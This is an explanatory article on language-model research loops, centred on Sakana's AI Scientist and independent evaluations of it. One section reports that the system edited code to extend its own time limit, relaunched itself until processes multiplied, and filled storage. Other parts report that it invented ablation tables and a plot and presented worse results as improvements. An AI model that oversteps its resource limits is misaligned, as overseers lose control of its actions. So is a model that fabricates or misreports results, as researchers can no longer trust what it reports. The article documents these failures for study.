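# AI Scientist Agent Loops: How Language Models Propose Experiments, Learn from a Written Record, and Go Wrong

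## How the loop works

In a research loop, a language model proposes an experiment, a computer runs it, and the outcome goes into a written record that the model reads before proposing the next one. Since about 2023, companies and universities have used such loops to search for faster algorithms and to improve the training of neural networks. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which also writes up its experiments as a research paper.

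A language model by itself only continues text. An agent combines the model with software that runs the code it writes, opens files and returns the output to it as more text. The model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change from one question to the next, so a result from one day can affect the next day's work only if the software saves it and includes it in the model's input again. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that has no such stored record and on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

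Automated discovery is much older than language models. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that started in 1965, proposed molecular structures to explain a chemist's mass-spectrometer readings. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's AM varied and combined mathematical concepts, using hand-written rules about which ones were interesting. His later program EURISKO could also change the rules. In the 2000s, Ross King and colleagues' Robot Scientist formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots. For each system, people first had to define in a formal language what a hypothesis could look like. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that before language models, AI could help only with narrow tasks of this sort. A language model can propose anything that can be written as text or code, and its record can be ordinary prose.

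### One turn of the loop

At the start of each turn, the software gives the model the task and some or all of the record. The model writes a candidate, which may be a whole program, a change to a few lines of code, or a plan for an experiment. The software runs the candidate, and a scorer judges the outcome, usually with a number. The model or the software then adds an entry to the record: what changed, what it scored, and often a sentence on why. The AI Scientist writes these notes in the style of a laboratory journal. The next turn starts from the longer record, and the loop repeats until the time or money runs out.

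Du puts this into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The first equation describes the proposal. The turn number is $t$, and $a_t$ is the action, which here is the candidate. The policy $\pi_\theta$, which turns input into action, is the language model with weights $\theta$. The weights do not change, so $\theta$ has no subscript $t$. The new input, such as an error message, is $x_t$, and the goal is $g_t$. The current record is $M_t$, and $R$ is the reading step, which may return the whole file or only the entries that most resemble $x_t$.

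The second equation describes how the record is updated. $o_t$ is what the run returned, $r_t$ is the score, and $U$ produces the next version of the record. $U$ can append an entry, and it can also summarise, merge or delete old ones. The updated record then influences the next candidate, whose outcome is used to update the record again. Du points out that one bad entry can therefore affect many later steps.

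Reading earlier work does seem to help. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran eight agents in parallel on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Each agent normally starts from one or two earlier solutions and information about them. After 72 hours, the system averaged the 76th percentile of the contest leaderboards. When every agent had to start from nothing, it averaged the 65th percentile, hardly higher than after 24 hours. Starting from nothing removes both the earlier solutions and the practice of building on the better ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

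### Three turns on a toy task

Suppose the task is to train a small network that sorts photographs into ten kinds. The example and its numbers are invented. The score is accuracy, in percent, on photographs that the network did not train on. The record starts with one entry:

```
Run 0. Starting program. Learning rate 0.10, 10 epochs.
       Validation accuracy 90.0, training accuracy 98.
```

An epoch is one pass through the training photographs, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The gap between 98 and 90 suggests overfitting: the network has fitted peculiarities of the training photographs. A common remedy is to mirror some of the photographs at random. The model proposes that, and in the same candidate doubles the learning rate to speed things up. The score drops. After turn 1 the record has a second entry:

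```
Run 1. Random mirroring added, learning rate 0.20.
       Validation 84.1. Training error jumped in epoch 1.
       Conclusion: 0.20 is too high. Mirroring not yet tested alone.
```

This entry more or less dictates the next candidate, which keeps the mirroring and puts the learning rate back. After turn 2 the record continues:

```
Run 2. Random mirroring, learning rate 0.10.
       Validation 91.4, training 94 and still rising at the end.
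       Conclusion: mirroring helps, keep it. 10 epochs may be too few.
```

So the third candidate trains for longer:

```
Run 3. As run 2, with 20 epochs.
       Validation 92.6.
       Conclusion: longer training helps, keep it.
```

Now change only the conclusion of run 1, leaving its measurements as they were, and let the loop go on from there:

```
Run 1. Random mirroring added, learning rate 0.20.
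       Validation 84.1. Training error jumped in epoch 1.
       Conclusion: mirroring hurts. Do not use it.
Run 2. No mirroring, learning rate 0.10, weight decay added.
       Validation 90.3.
       Conclusion: weight decay beats altering the photographs. Keep it.
Run 3. Weight decay doubled, photographs unaltered.
       Validation 90.1.
       Conclusion: overfitting is not the problem. Try a larger network.
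```

Weight decay, another remedy for overfitting, penalizes large weights. By run 3 the mistake has grown from a rule about mirroring into a rule about altering photographs in any way, and then into a wrong diagnosis of the whole problem. No run has tried mirroring at the old learning rate, and the model is unlikely to propose it while working from this record. Deleting the false sentence in run 1 would no longer help much, because the entries for runs 2 and 3 repeat the mistake in other words.

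Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call it error reproduction when a wrong rule shapes a run and the agent then derives the same wrong rule from the log of that run. Their direct evidence for this mechanism is an association between earlier and later rules, which doesn't prove it. Their success rates are more informative. They tested three language models on three sets of tasks (household chores in a text game, online shopping, and simple science experiments), once with a store of past runs and once with a store that also held rules drawn from those runs. Adding the rules lowered the success rate in seven of the nine comparisons. The worst case was Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, which fell from 20.0% to 7.2%, below its 9.4% with no memory at all. Both exceptions came from Gemma-4-31B, so some models apparently handle unreliable rules better.

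Other measurements support this. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent that stores its own imperfect runs does worse from the start than one whose store holds correct runs. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. A language model that judged these failures traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item was wrong. In most of the other 32%, it was sound but did not apply, or the agent misused it. One of the wrong rules contradicted the run it came from, as the conclusion in the toy record does. The line "training error jumped in epoch 1" is still under run 1, so a reader could go back to it and correct the conclusion. If the record kept only conclusions, the reader could not make this correction.

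### What the scorer can and cannot tell

The toy record has a second weakness. In the spoiled version, run 2 beat the starting program by 0.3 points, and the record lists this as a success for weight decay, but whether it was a success depends on the scorer.

Some scorers are exact tests. A program can count the operations in a proposed algorithm and check that its answers are right, with the same result every time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) credits this nearly free checking with better bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and contrasts it with biology, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. An exact test can still test the wrong thing, and then the loop will find candidates that pass for the wrong reason.

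Most machine-learning loops use a noisy metric such as validation accuracy, which varies slightly with chance differences in the training or the data. Where no number captures what the researchers want, as with the quality of a paper, a second language model may act as judge. Lu and colleagues built such a judge for the AI Scientist and tested it on papers that a conference had already accepted or rejected. It would have accepted 45% of the rejected papers, or 52% of those too recent to be in its training data. The corresponding figure for human reviewers, from an earlier experiment on other papers, is 17%. The judge wrongly rejected far fewer good papers than the humans did (17% against 52%), so its overall accuracy looks similar. But a loop that keeps whatever the judge accepts will suffer mostly from wrong acceptances.

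When the metric is noisy, it matters which data produce the score. A loop uses validation data to choose between candidates and holds back test data to measure the final choice once. After hundreds of choices, the winner's validation score partly reflects how good the candidate is and partly how well it happened to suit the validation examples. The test score avoids this bias as long as nobody uses it to choose between candidates.

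Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided the validation data into one part to steer the search and another to pick the final solution, and hid the labels of both from the agents. When they instead let the agents split the data and report their own scores, the average standing was 57 after 24 hours and no better after 72 hours. With the fixed, hidden split, it rose from 72 to 76 over the same period. They attribute the stagnation to lucky splits that made poor solutions look good, rather than to overfitting, as earlier researchers had. They have a fair argument, because once the split was fixed, test results kept rising even when they picked the winner on the same data that had steered the search. Part of the gain may also come from avoiding bugs that agents introduce when they write their own scoring code. One such bug gave a perfect validation score whatever the data, so no later solution could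 register as an improvement.

### Seeds and the best of many

The same program gives different scores from run to run, even when the data is fixed. A network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are chosen at random, and a number called the random seed determines both. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small image classifier 10,000 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The gap between the worst and best runs is large enough that many computer-vision researchers would accept it as a real advance.

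Loops tend to use short training runs because they take less compute, but short runs are noisier. In a similar experiment, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) found a standard deviation of 0.56 points after 4 epochs and 0.15 after 64. After the long training, the quarter of networks that scored best on one half of the test data were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. After the short training, networks that scored well on one half did tend to score well on the other, but this advantage came from the seed and will not carry over when someone reruns the change with a different one.

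Fine-tuning a large model can produce even more variation between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught existing models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they attributed small differences in accuracy to differences between their training texts, and they built five new text collections on that basis. They then trained one version three times with different seeds and got accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain. They calculated that confirming even the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version.

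Now let a loop try many changes and report the best. Selection inflation is the overstatement that arises when the best of many noisy scores is reported as if it were the only one. If none of $N$ changes has any effect, and the scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best will on average look better than the starting program by

$$\sigma \cdot \kappa_N,$$

where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. For 20 it is about 1.87 and for 100 about 2.51. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, then, the best of 20 useless changes looks about 0.9 points better than the starting program, and the best of 100 about 1.25. Picard's seeds fit the formula well. For 10,000 draws it predicts a best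 run 0.89 points above the average, and the actual best was 0.81 above.

Usually some changes do have an effect, so part of the winner's apparent gain is real. In Hu and Tang's model, if the true effects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the noise, the best of 20 changes looks about 1.3 points better, and half of that gain is real. In their own runs, most changes were harmful. They had Qwen models rewrite the instructions the same models used to answer questions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were improvements. When they used 16 questions to choose which rewrites to keep, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for choosing. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

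The number of examples matters much more than the number of attempts. According to *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), the standard bound on the gap grows only with the square root of $\log N$ but shrinks with the square root of the number of validation cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it. This helps explain why two studies found different amounts of overfitting. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to look for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. Over 34 candidates, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports little overfitting when Claude agents worked on eight ordinary machine-learning problems, but each of those validation sets had at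 least 5,000 examples.

Bertran and colleagues also found that agents did as well or better when they learned only whether a candidate beat the best so far, not its score. This feedback gives agents much less room to fit chance patterns in the data. Instructions also affect overfitting. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to raise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models scored more than 10% better on that data than on fresh data.

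A loop can check its progress on examples it never uses to choose between versions. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 such questions, at about a tenth of the cost of the search. This removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain in their experiments.

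## The first AI Scientist: a fixed plan and a journal

Sakana AI and researchers from the universities of Oxford and British Columbia released the first version of the AI Scientist in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an outer loop that produces research ideas and keeps them in an archive. For each idea, an inner loop runs up to five experiments and keeps notes on them in a journal. The system then writes a paper from the journal. This version ran on the language models of 2024 and Sakana has since replaced it, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current systems.

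### The template and the archive of ideas

The system needs a template that people write in advance: a short program that trains a small model and saves the results, a script that plots them, and an empty paper in conference format. Lu and colleagues used three templates. One trains a small language model on text such as the works of Shakespeare. Another uses points in a plane to train diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The third is about grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has fitted its training examples.

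To get a new idea, the software shows the language model the template's code and all the ideas in the archive, and asks for the next one. The prompt describes the model as "an ambitious AI PhD student". The model gives each idea a title, an experimental plan, and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt includes an instruction to score cautiously, but Lu and colleagues noticed that the model tended to overrate its ideas.

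A literature search then filters the ideas. The model has up to ten rounds to search Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and sees the top ten results for each query. If it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, it labels the idea as not novel and the system discards it. If it finds none, the idea passes, so a poor search can let through an idea that isn't new. Across four language models and the three templates, 515 of 616 ideas passed.

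In the original design, the archive also holds review scores for papers from earlier ideas, so that results can influence later proposals. Lu and colleagues left the scores out of their runs. They generated all the ideas first, which let them run the experiments in parallel, and the average review score did not drop. The model could therefore avoid repeating an earlier idea, but it had no information about whether that idea had worked, so results influenced only the inner loop.

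### Five experiments and a journal

The inner loop uses Aider, a coding assistant that edits files with a language model. Aider receives the idea and the template's baseline results, and plans up to five runs. It edits the program for the first run, and the software runs the program with a fixed command and a two-hour limit. If the program crashes or runs out of time, Aider gets the error message and tries to repair the code, up to four times. After a successful run, Aider gets the results and writes a note about them in the journal, a text file called `notes.txt`. Then it reconsiders the plan and edits the program for the next run.

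Aider can revise the plan between runs, but the experiments always form a single sequence, with no separate step that compares the versions and returns to the best one. The template's program produces the measurements, and the language model interprets them. Because there are so few runs, Aider receives the whole record at every step, with no need to summarise or search it.

The journal is also the main source for the paper. After the last run, Aider is told that somebody else will use the file to write a report, and it adds a description of each figure. These descriptions matter because the 2024 system could not view images. Aider then writes the paper section by section, with instructions to use only real results from the notes and figures. It searches for references for up to 20 rounds, revises the text once to remove repetition, and corrects typesetting errors. Finally, an automated reviewer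 scores the paper.

### One paper from idea to claim

Lu and colleagues examine in detail one generated paper, *DualScale Diffusion*, which the system produced with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the diffusion template. The data are four sets of points, shaped like a circle, a dinosaur, a line and two crescent moons. The metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an estimate of how far the distribution of generated points is from that of the real ones, so lower values are better.

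The idea was to split the network into two branches to help it capture both the overall shape and the fine detail. A "global" branch receives the original point, and a "local" branch receives a version that an extra layer expands from two numbers to four. A second, small network sets how much weight each branch gets at each stage of noise removal. The model gave this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty, and the idea passed the literature search.

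The first run gave both branches a fixed, equal weight. The second used learned weights, the third studied how those weights change, and the last made the weighting network deeper. (The paper numbers this last one run 5 and lists no run 4.) These are the KL divergences in the paper:

| Run | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Fixed weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
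| Learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Weight analysis | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Deeper weighting network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

Lu and colleagues compared the main results with the experiment logs and found that every number matched, correctly rounded to three decimals. But some of the text around the table is wrong. The abstract correctly highlights a 12.8% reduction in divergence on the dinosaur dataset, but the conclusion claims reductions "across all datasets", when divergence on the moons dataset rose from 0.090 to 0.093. The results section lists this increase as a "3.3% improvement".

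The paper credits the learned weights for the gains, but on the dinosaur the fixed weights did better than any of the learned ones, with a reduction of 17%. The learned weights look more useful on the circle and the line, where the fixed weights were worse than the baseline and the final version was 2.5% and 5.0% better than it, respectively. Two branches also make the network much larger, and training took about twice as long. No run tested an ordinary network of the same size, so the extra capacity alone might explain the gains.

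They might also be noise. The weight-analysis run scored 1.034 on the dinosaur, worse than the baseline. If that run only recorded the weights of the previous network, as its name suggests, then the same design scored 0.871 one time and 1.034 the next. That difference of 0.163 is larger than the headline gain of 0.127. The paper gives a single number for each run and shape, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary with the seed. It mentions that results on the dinosaur are more variable, but only as a limitation of the method.

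The code also contains a mistake. The extra layer expands each point to four numbers, but the local branch uses only the first two, so it never gets the richer input that the paper describes. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network works as a mixture of experts, which combines the outputs of several networks using weights set by another network. Sakana AI acknowledged in its announcement that the paper had "a slightly unconvincing interpretation of why its method is successful".

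Other statements had no basis in the record. According to the paper, the experiments ran on an Nvidia V100 processor, but they ran on an H100, and the system had no information about the hardware. The system also guessed the version of the PyTorch software. The paper describes "sharper contours" in the later dinosaur pictures, which the system could not see. Lu and colleagues looked at the pictures and agreed that the samples improved, so this claim may well be true.

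Overall, they put the system at the level of a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not fully understand why it works. That fairly describes the coding mistake and the doubtful explanation, but not the error on the moons dataset, because noticing it only requires comparing two numbers printed next to each other.

### Costs and known errors

Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper, mostly for language model fees. Their totals imply a wider range, from about 30 cents with DeepSeek Coder to $23 with GPT-4o on the grokking template. The papers they considered the best, those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost about $9 on average. A batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight H100 processors.

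The paper is open about the system's errors. Some come from the experiments, and an accurate journal does not help with those. In the language-modelling template, a few ideas gave the network access to characters it was supposed to predict. Its score improved, and the journal recorded a success. Other programs changed the metric, and the write-up then compared the new numbers with a baseline measured the old way. The system also had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger.

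The write-up sometimes contained invented results. An early writing prompt called for confidence intervals and ablations in every paper, and when the system had not run any ablations, it occasionally made up an entire table of them. Lu and colleagues report that they solved this by telling the system to include only results it had observed. Even so, one of the ten papers they present contains an invented plot. They advise readers to check the code by hand before trusting a result, and to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas.

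The most widely discussed problems involved limits on the run's time and computing resources. When experiments took longer than two hours, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of speeding up the experiment. In another case, it wrote code that launched the system again, and the number of running processes grew until someone intervened. One program it wrote saved a copy of its network after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

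The first of these probably happened because the software returned a timeout to Aider as an error to repair, and a longer limit makes that error go away. Very little prevented such edits, because the code ran with hardly any isolation from the rest of the computer. This freedom was occasionally useful. Lu and colleagues forgot to create an output folder in the grokking template, and the system found and fixed the problem in every run that led to a paper. They still recommend running the system in an isolated container with restricted internet access and storage.

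### An independent evaluation

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. Baumgart, a third-year computer science student, installed it and ran the experiments, which explored how to make recommender systems use less energy. The system used GPT-4o and a template that trained a simple algorithm to predict film ratings on MovieLens-100k, a small public dataset. The evaluators supplied two ideas, as the system requires, and it generated ten more.

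Five of the 12 ideas failed because of coding errors that the system could not repair, often after it had written several flawed versions of the same code. Later papers, including Eulig (2026), *Position*, cite this 42% failure rate. With 12 ideas, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%, but other results are similar. In Lu and colleagues' own tables, 38% of the ideas that passed the novelty check did not complete their experiments, and with GPT-4o it was 49%. Papoyan (2025), *AI Scientist in Practice*, repeated the evaluation at the same university with the same dataset and found three failures in eight.

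A program that runs can still test the wrong thing. One of the evaluators' ideas was e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation divides the data into k parts and trains k times, each time testing on a different part. The e-fold method saves energy by adjusting the number of parts. The system planned to try the values 2, 3, 4 and 5 for e, but the code left it at 2 throughout. The system also did not re-run k-fold cross-validation for comparison, perhaps partly because the standard prompt tells the model not to bother re-running the baseline. It still presented e-fold as the better performer, although by design the method can only save energy.

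Beel and colleagues also measured how much the code changed. The template had 6,260 characters. Aider added an average of 529 in the first iteration, or 8%, and then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the next four. (The abstract gives 8% for every iteration, but the figure applies only to the first.) In four of the seven experiments that worked, the length barely changed after the first iteration. This measure is crude, because replacing one setting with another can leave the length the same. In the e-fold case, though, the constant length fits the error, since the value of e also stayed the same and the journal did not lead to the planned experiments.

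The literature search labelled all 12 ideas as novel, though it had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials. One of the 12 was micro-batching, a well-known way of processing training examples in small groups. Another was e-fold cross-validation, although Semantic Scholar already listed papers with that term. Beel and colleagues blame the system's reliance on keywords. Papoyan judged that all five ideas behind the finished papers were already known, but the system had marked four of them as novel.

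More thorough checks find borrowed ideas in other AI-generated research too. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts looked specifically for similarities between 50 research documents written by language models and earlier work. They judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing methods or borrowed significantly from them, without crediting the originals. Plagiarism detectors failed to catch the copying.

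All seven working experiments led to a paper. Four of these papers contained incorrect or invented numbers, both in the experimental settings and in the results. The evaluators do not separate invented numbers from real ones put in the wrong place. Lu and colleagues had found no errors in the main results of *DualScale Diffusion*, but that was a single paper, written by their best model. Four of the Siegen papers had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper cited five sources, most of them old.

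One paper claimed that its algorithm was more energy-efficient, but training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds while memory use had gone up. The paper did not discuss the extra memory or whether the one-second difference could be due to chance. None of the results had confidence intervals. The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but not for any of their most serious faults.

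Beel and colleagues were still impressed. They compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate in a hurry, and think some instructors would pass them if they were graded without a look at the code. Model fees came to $42, or $6 per paper. Each paper took about 3.5 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 20 to 40 hours for a student doing everything alone. Much of the human time went into writing the template, which took 15 hours, although the evaluators had at first assumed a prompt would be enough. They think the system's faults are technical problems that later versions will probably overcome.

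### What the later version changed

The successor, which Lu and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, writes its own starting code, so people no longer have to supply a template. It also replaces the single line of experiments with a search tree. It repeats experiments with different random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. For *DualScale Diffusion*, these repeats could have shown whether the gain on the dinosaur was real.

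Several other changes correspond to faults in the first version. A model that can read images now inspects the plots and checks that the captions match them. Another model criticises the code after each run. The system keeps a list of the settings it has already tried, which should make it less likely to test the same value five times. It also has a separate stage for ablations. It now searches the literature while developing an idea, whereas the first version did so only to filter finished ideas.

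Lu and colleagues report that the new system still produces naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methodology and inaccurate citations. They also describe no step that checks a paper's claims against the recorded numbers, so a paper could still present an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as an improvement.

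## The second AI Scientist: a search tree and peer review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the second AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues ran it on newer models for their *Nature* paper, where they call it the template-free AI Scientist. The user supplies a broad topic, such as a workshop's call for papers. A language model searches the literature while writing proposals as short abstracts, and the software turns a proposal into experiments.

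The system still gets some human-written code. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush points out an instruction in the idea-generation prompt: "Ensure that the proposal can be done starting from the provided codebase." Sakana's published example files contain generic code for loading data and training a network, so they restrict the topic much less than the old templates did. lovkush also quotes Sakana's warning in the software's online repository that the new version succeeds less often than the old one, and that its papers are not necessarily better, especially when a strong template is available.

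### Four stages of experiments

The experiments go through four stages, each with its own stopping rule. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that stay fixed during a training run.

| Stage | Purpose | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a minimal version of the idea working | A basic prototype runs successfully |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Build a solid baseline | Training curves level off and the program runs on at least two datasets |
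| 3. Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| 4. Ablation studies | Find out which components matter | The computing budget runs out |

codepointer, in *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, walks through the published code and shows that a language model checks whether a stage is complete. It returns a verdict, its reasons and a list of unmet criteria. Yamada and colleagues allowed one hour per experiment and at most 57 experiments per paper, with 21 in one stage and 12 in each of the others. If the runs in stage 3 finish much sooner than they need to, the system suggests more complex experiments.

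Each experiment is a node in a tree, and its children are experiments that start from its code. To create a node, a language model writes a plan and a program, and the software runs the program. If the program crashes, the software saves the error message and marks the node as buggy. Otherwise, the program saves its results to files, and a second script plots them. A model that can read images then inspects the plots. If it finds a problem, such as a missing legend or a misleading axis, the software also marks the node as buggy. It marks all other nodes as non-buggy.

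A finished node contains the plan, the program, any error message, the running time, the measurements, another model's criticism of the code, the plotting script, the locations of the plots, comments on them, and a label of buggy or non-buggy. A program that tests the wrong hypothesis, or tests on its training data, is still labeled non-buggy if it runs and its plots look fine. The written criticism might mention such a fault, but it doesn't determine the label.

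Lu and colleagues show one tree from a project on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy but misleading clue. The root node built a dataset of handwritten digits whose colours gave away the answer, to test whether slower learning in some weights would make the network rely less on colour. Other nodes fixed a crash, added a dataset of celebrity faces, and balanced the combinations of colour and digit so that no group was empty. The system also tuned the method's strength, tried it on bird photographs, and ran ablations on details such as the length of the warm-up. Much of this is ordinary debugging and data preparation, which the first AI Scientist's template already covered.

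### Choosing a node and repeating it

At each step the system picks several nodes to extend in parallel, up to four by default. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it refines the most promising non-buggy node. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4o judges which node is most promising based on the measurements, how training progressed and the quality of the plots.

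Ranking nodes by score would be hard here, because one node may measure its loss on digits and another on faces, or the two may define the loss differently. For this reason, the code that codepointer examined includes a warning to the model not to rely too heavily on validation loss. The system instead relies on a language model's overall impression of the nodes. This lets it compare quite different experiments, but a well-presented node may beat a sounder one. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah later audited this selection step in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2026).

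At the end of a stage, a language model compares the last node on each branch and chooses one as the root of the next stage. The software then creates replication nodes, which rerun the chosen program with different random seeds, three times by default. An aggregation node combines the results of these runs into plots with means and standard deviations, without running a new experiment.

Rerunning the chosen program with new seeds can remove much of the inflation that comes from selecting a lucky score. Suppose 12 equally good programs have scores that vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the system chooses the highest. On average, the winner's first score is about 0.8 points too high. The average of three new runs does not have this bias, and its standard error is about 0.3 points. But the system reruns only the program it has already chosen, so a better program with an unlucky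 first run may still be passed over. The new runs also use the same data, so a faulty split between training and test data would go undetected.

In stage 4, each ablation node removes or changes one component of the best program from stage 3. The software lists the ablations already tried so that they aren't repeated. *DualScale Diffusion* lacks a comparison with an ordinary network of the same size. That comparison would belong in this stage, but a language model would still have to propose it.

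### What the tree remembers

In the first AI Scientist, every experiment started from the program the previous one left, including its mistakes. In the tree, only the nodes below a mistaken edit inherit it. In the toy example, a model added mirroring and doubled the learning rate in one step. That would do less harm here, because another child of the same parent node could add mirroring alone. Failed experiments are useful too, because a repair can start from the exact code and error message.

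Much of this protection disappears at the end of a stage, when the search continues from a single node. The winner of stage 1 is the version that looked best before any tuning, so a design that needs an unusual learning rate may lose to a worse design that suits the default. Stage 2 then tunes only the winner. A pruned branch may also contain evidence against the winning idea, such as a variant that failed on a second dataset. A description of the winning program also doesn't include how many alternatives the system tried, which a reader needs to know to judge how much selection has inflated the result.

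After the search, the model that writes the final plotting script receives summaries of the baseline, the main research and the ablations, along with the locations of the saved results. According to codepointer, the software removes the headline scores from these summaries, so the script has to load the numbers from the files. This makes it hard for the model to invent or mistype a data point. The script can still load the wrong file, and the text can misdescribe a correct plot. To catch misdescriptions, an image-reading model compares each figure in the finished PDF with its caption and the passages that refer to it.

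### The workshop trial

Yamada and colleagues tested whether human reviewers would accept one of the system's papers. They chose "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The conference leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the trial. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review such papers.

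The system first produced about twenty ideas on the workshop's theme, then about twenty more after the researchers changed the prompt to ask for practical applications. The researchers selected three of the roughly forty ideas. For each, they ran the whole system several times with different seeds, read the resulting manuscripts and submitted the best one. Lu and colleagues list the criteria as fit with the workshop, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and proper formatting. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to a professor's in deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to see whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, and did not measure how often it does.

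One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it because the field had not yet decided how to treat AI-generated research. They had agreed beforehand to withdraw any accepted paper. The other two papers, on noisy labels and on detecting crop pests, scored too low to be accepted.

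The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three typical workshop papers each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would get in 97% of the time. So the result shows that the system's best output could match an ordinary workshop paper in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the system's usual output. In their own review, the researchers thought one paper was good enough for the workshop and none was good enough for the main conference.

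The successful paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained networks on arithmetic expressions and added a penalty for large changes in a network's representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help and sometimes made training worse. The negative result suited the workshop, and the reviewers liked how clearly the paper described it.

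Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data. A network can memorise repeated examples, so the experiment was a poor test of generalisation, and the penalty might have helped on expressions that weren't in the training data. The reviewers saw only the paper, so they had little chance of discovering the overlap, and replication nodes wouldn't have revealed it either.

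The manuscript had other visible faults. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss, and the text contradicted a figure in which a network with an attention mechanism clearly beat the basic network. The paper also did not cite the work that introduced the type of network it used. Its description of the penalty was so unclear that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sequence, when it applied to the numbers representing each input symbol. At least one reviewer seems to have been misled, because the published review describes a penalty on the hidden state.

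The experiments were also much narrower than the original idea. The system had planned to use two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, followed by translation and a set of geography questions. The finished paper has only the synthetic arithmetic, and the reviewers asked for broader tests.

### The Automated Reviewer

Three submissions are too few to compare different models or search budgets, so Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer, the AI judge they had built to score the system's papers. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini and follows the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading conference. The model reviews each paper five times, listing strengths and weaknesses and scoring qualities such as soundness and presentation. A sixth call, acting as area chair, combines the five reviews into an overall score from 1 to 10 and a decision to accept or reject.

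Lu and colleagues tested it on past ICLR submissions. They separated papers from 2017–2024, which might have been in the model's training data, from papers submitted in 2025, after the training data ended. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
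|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
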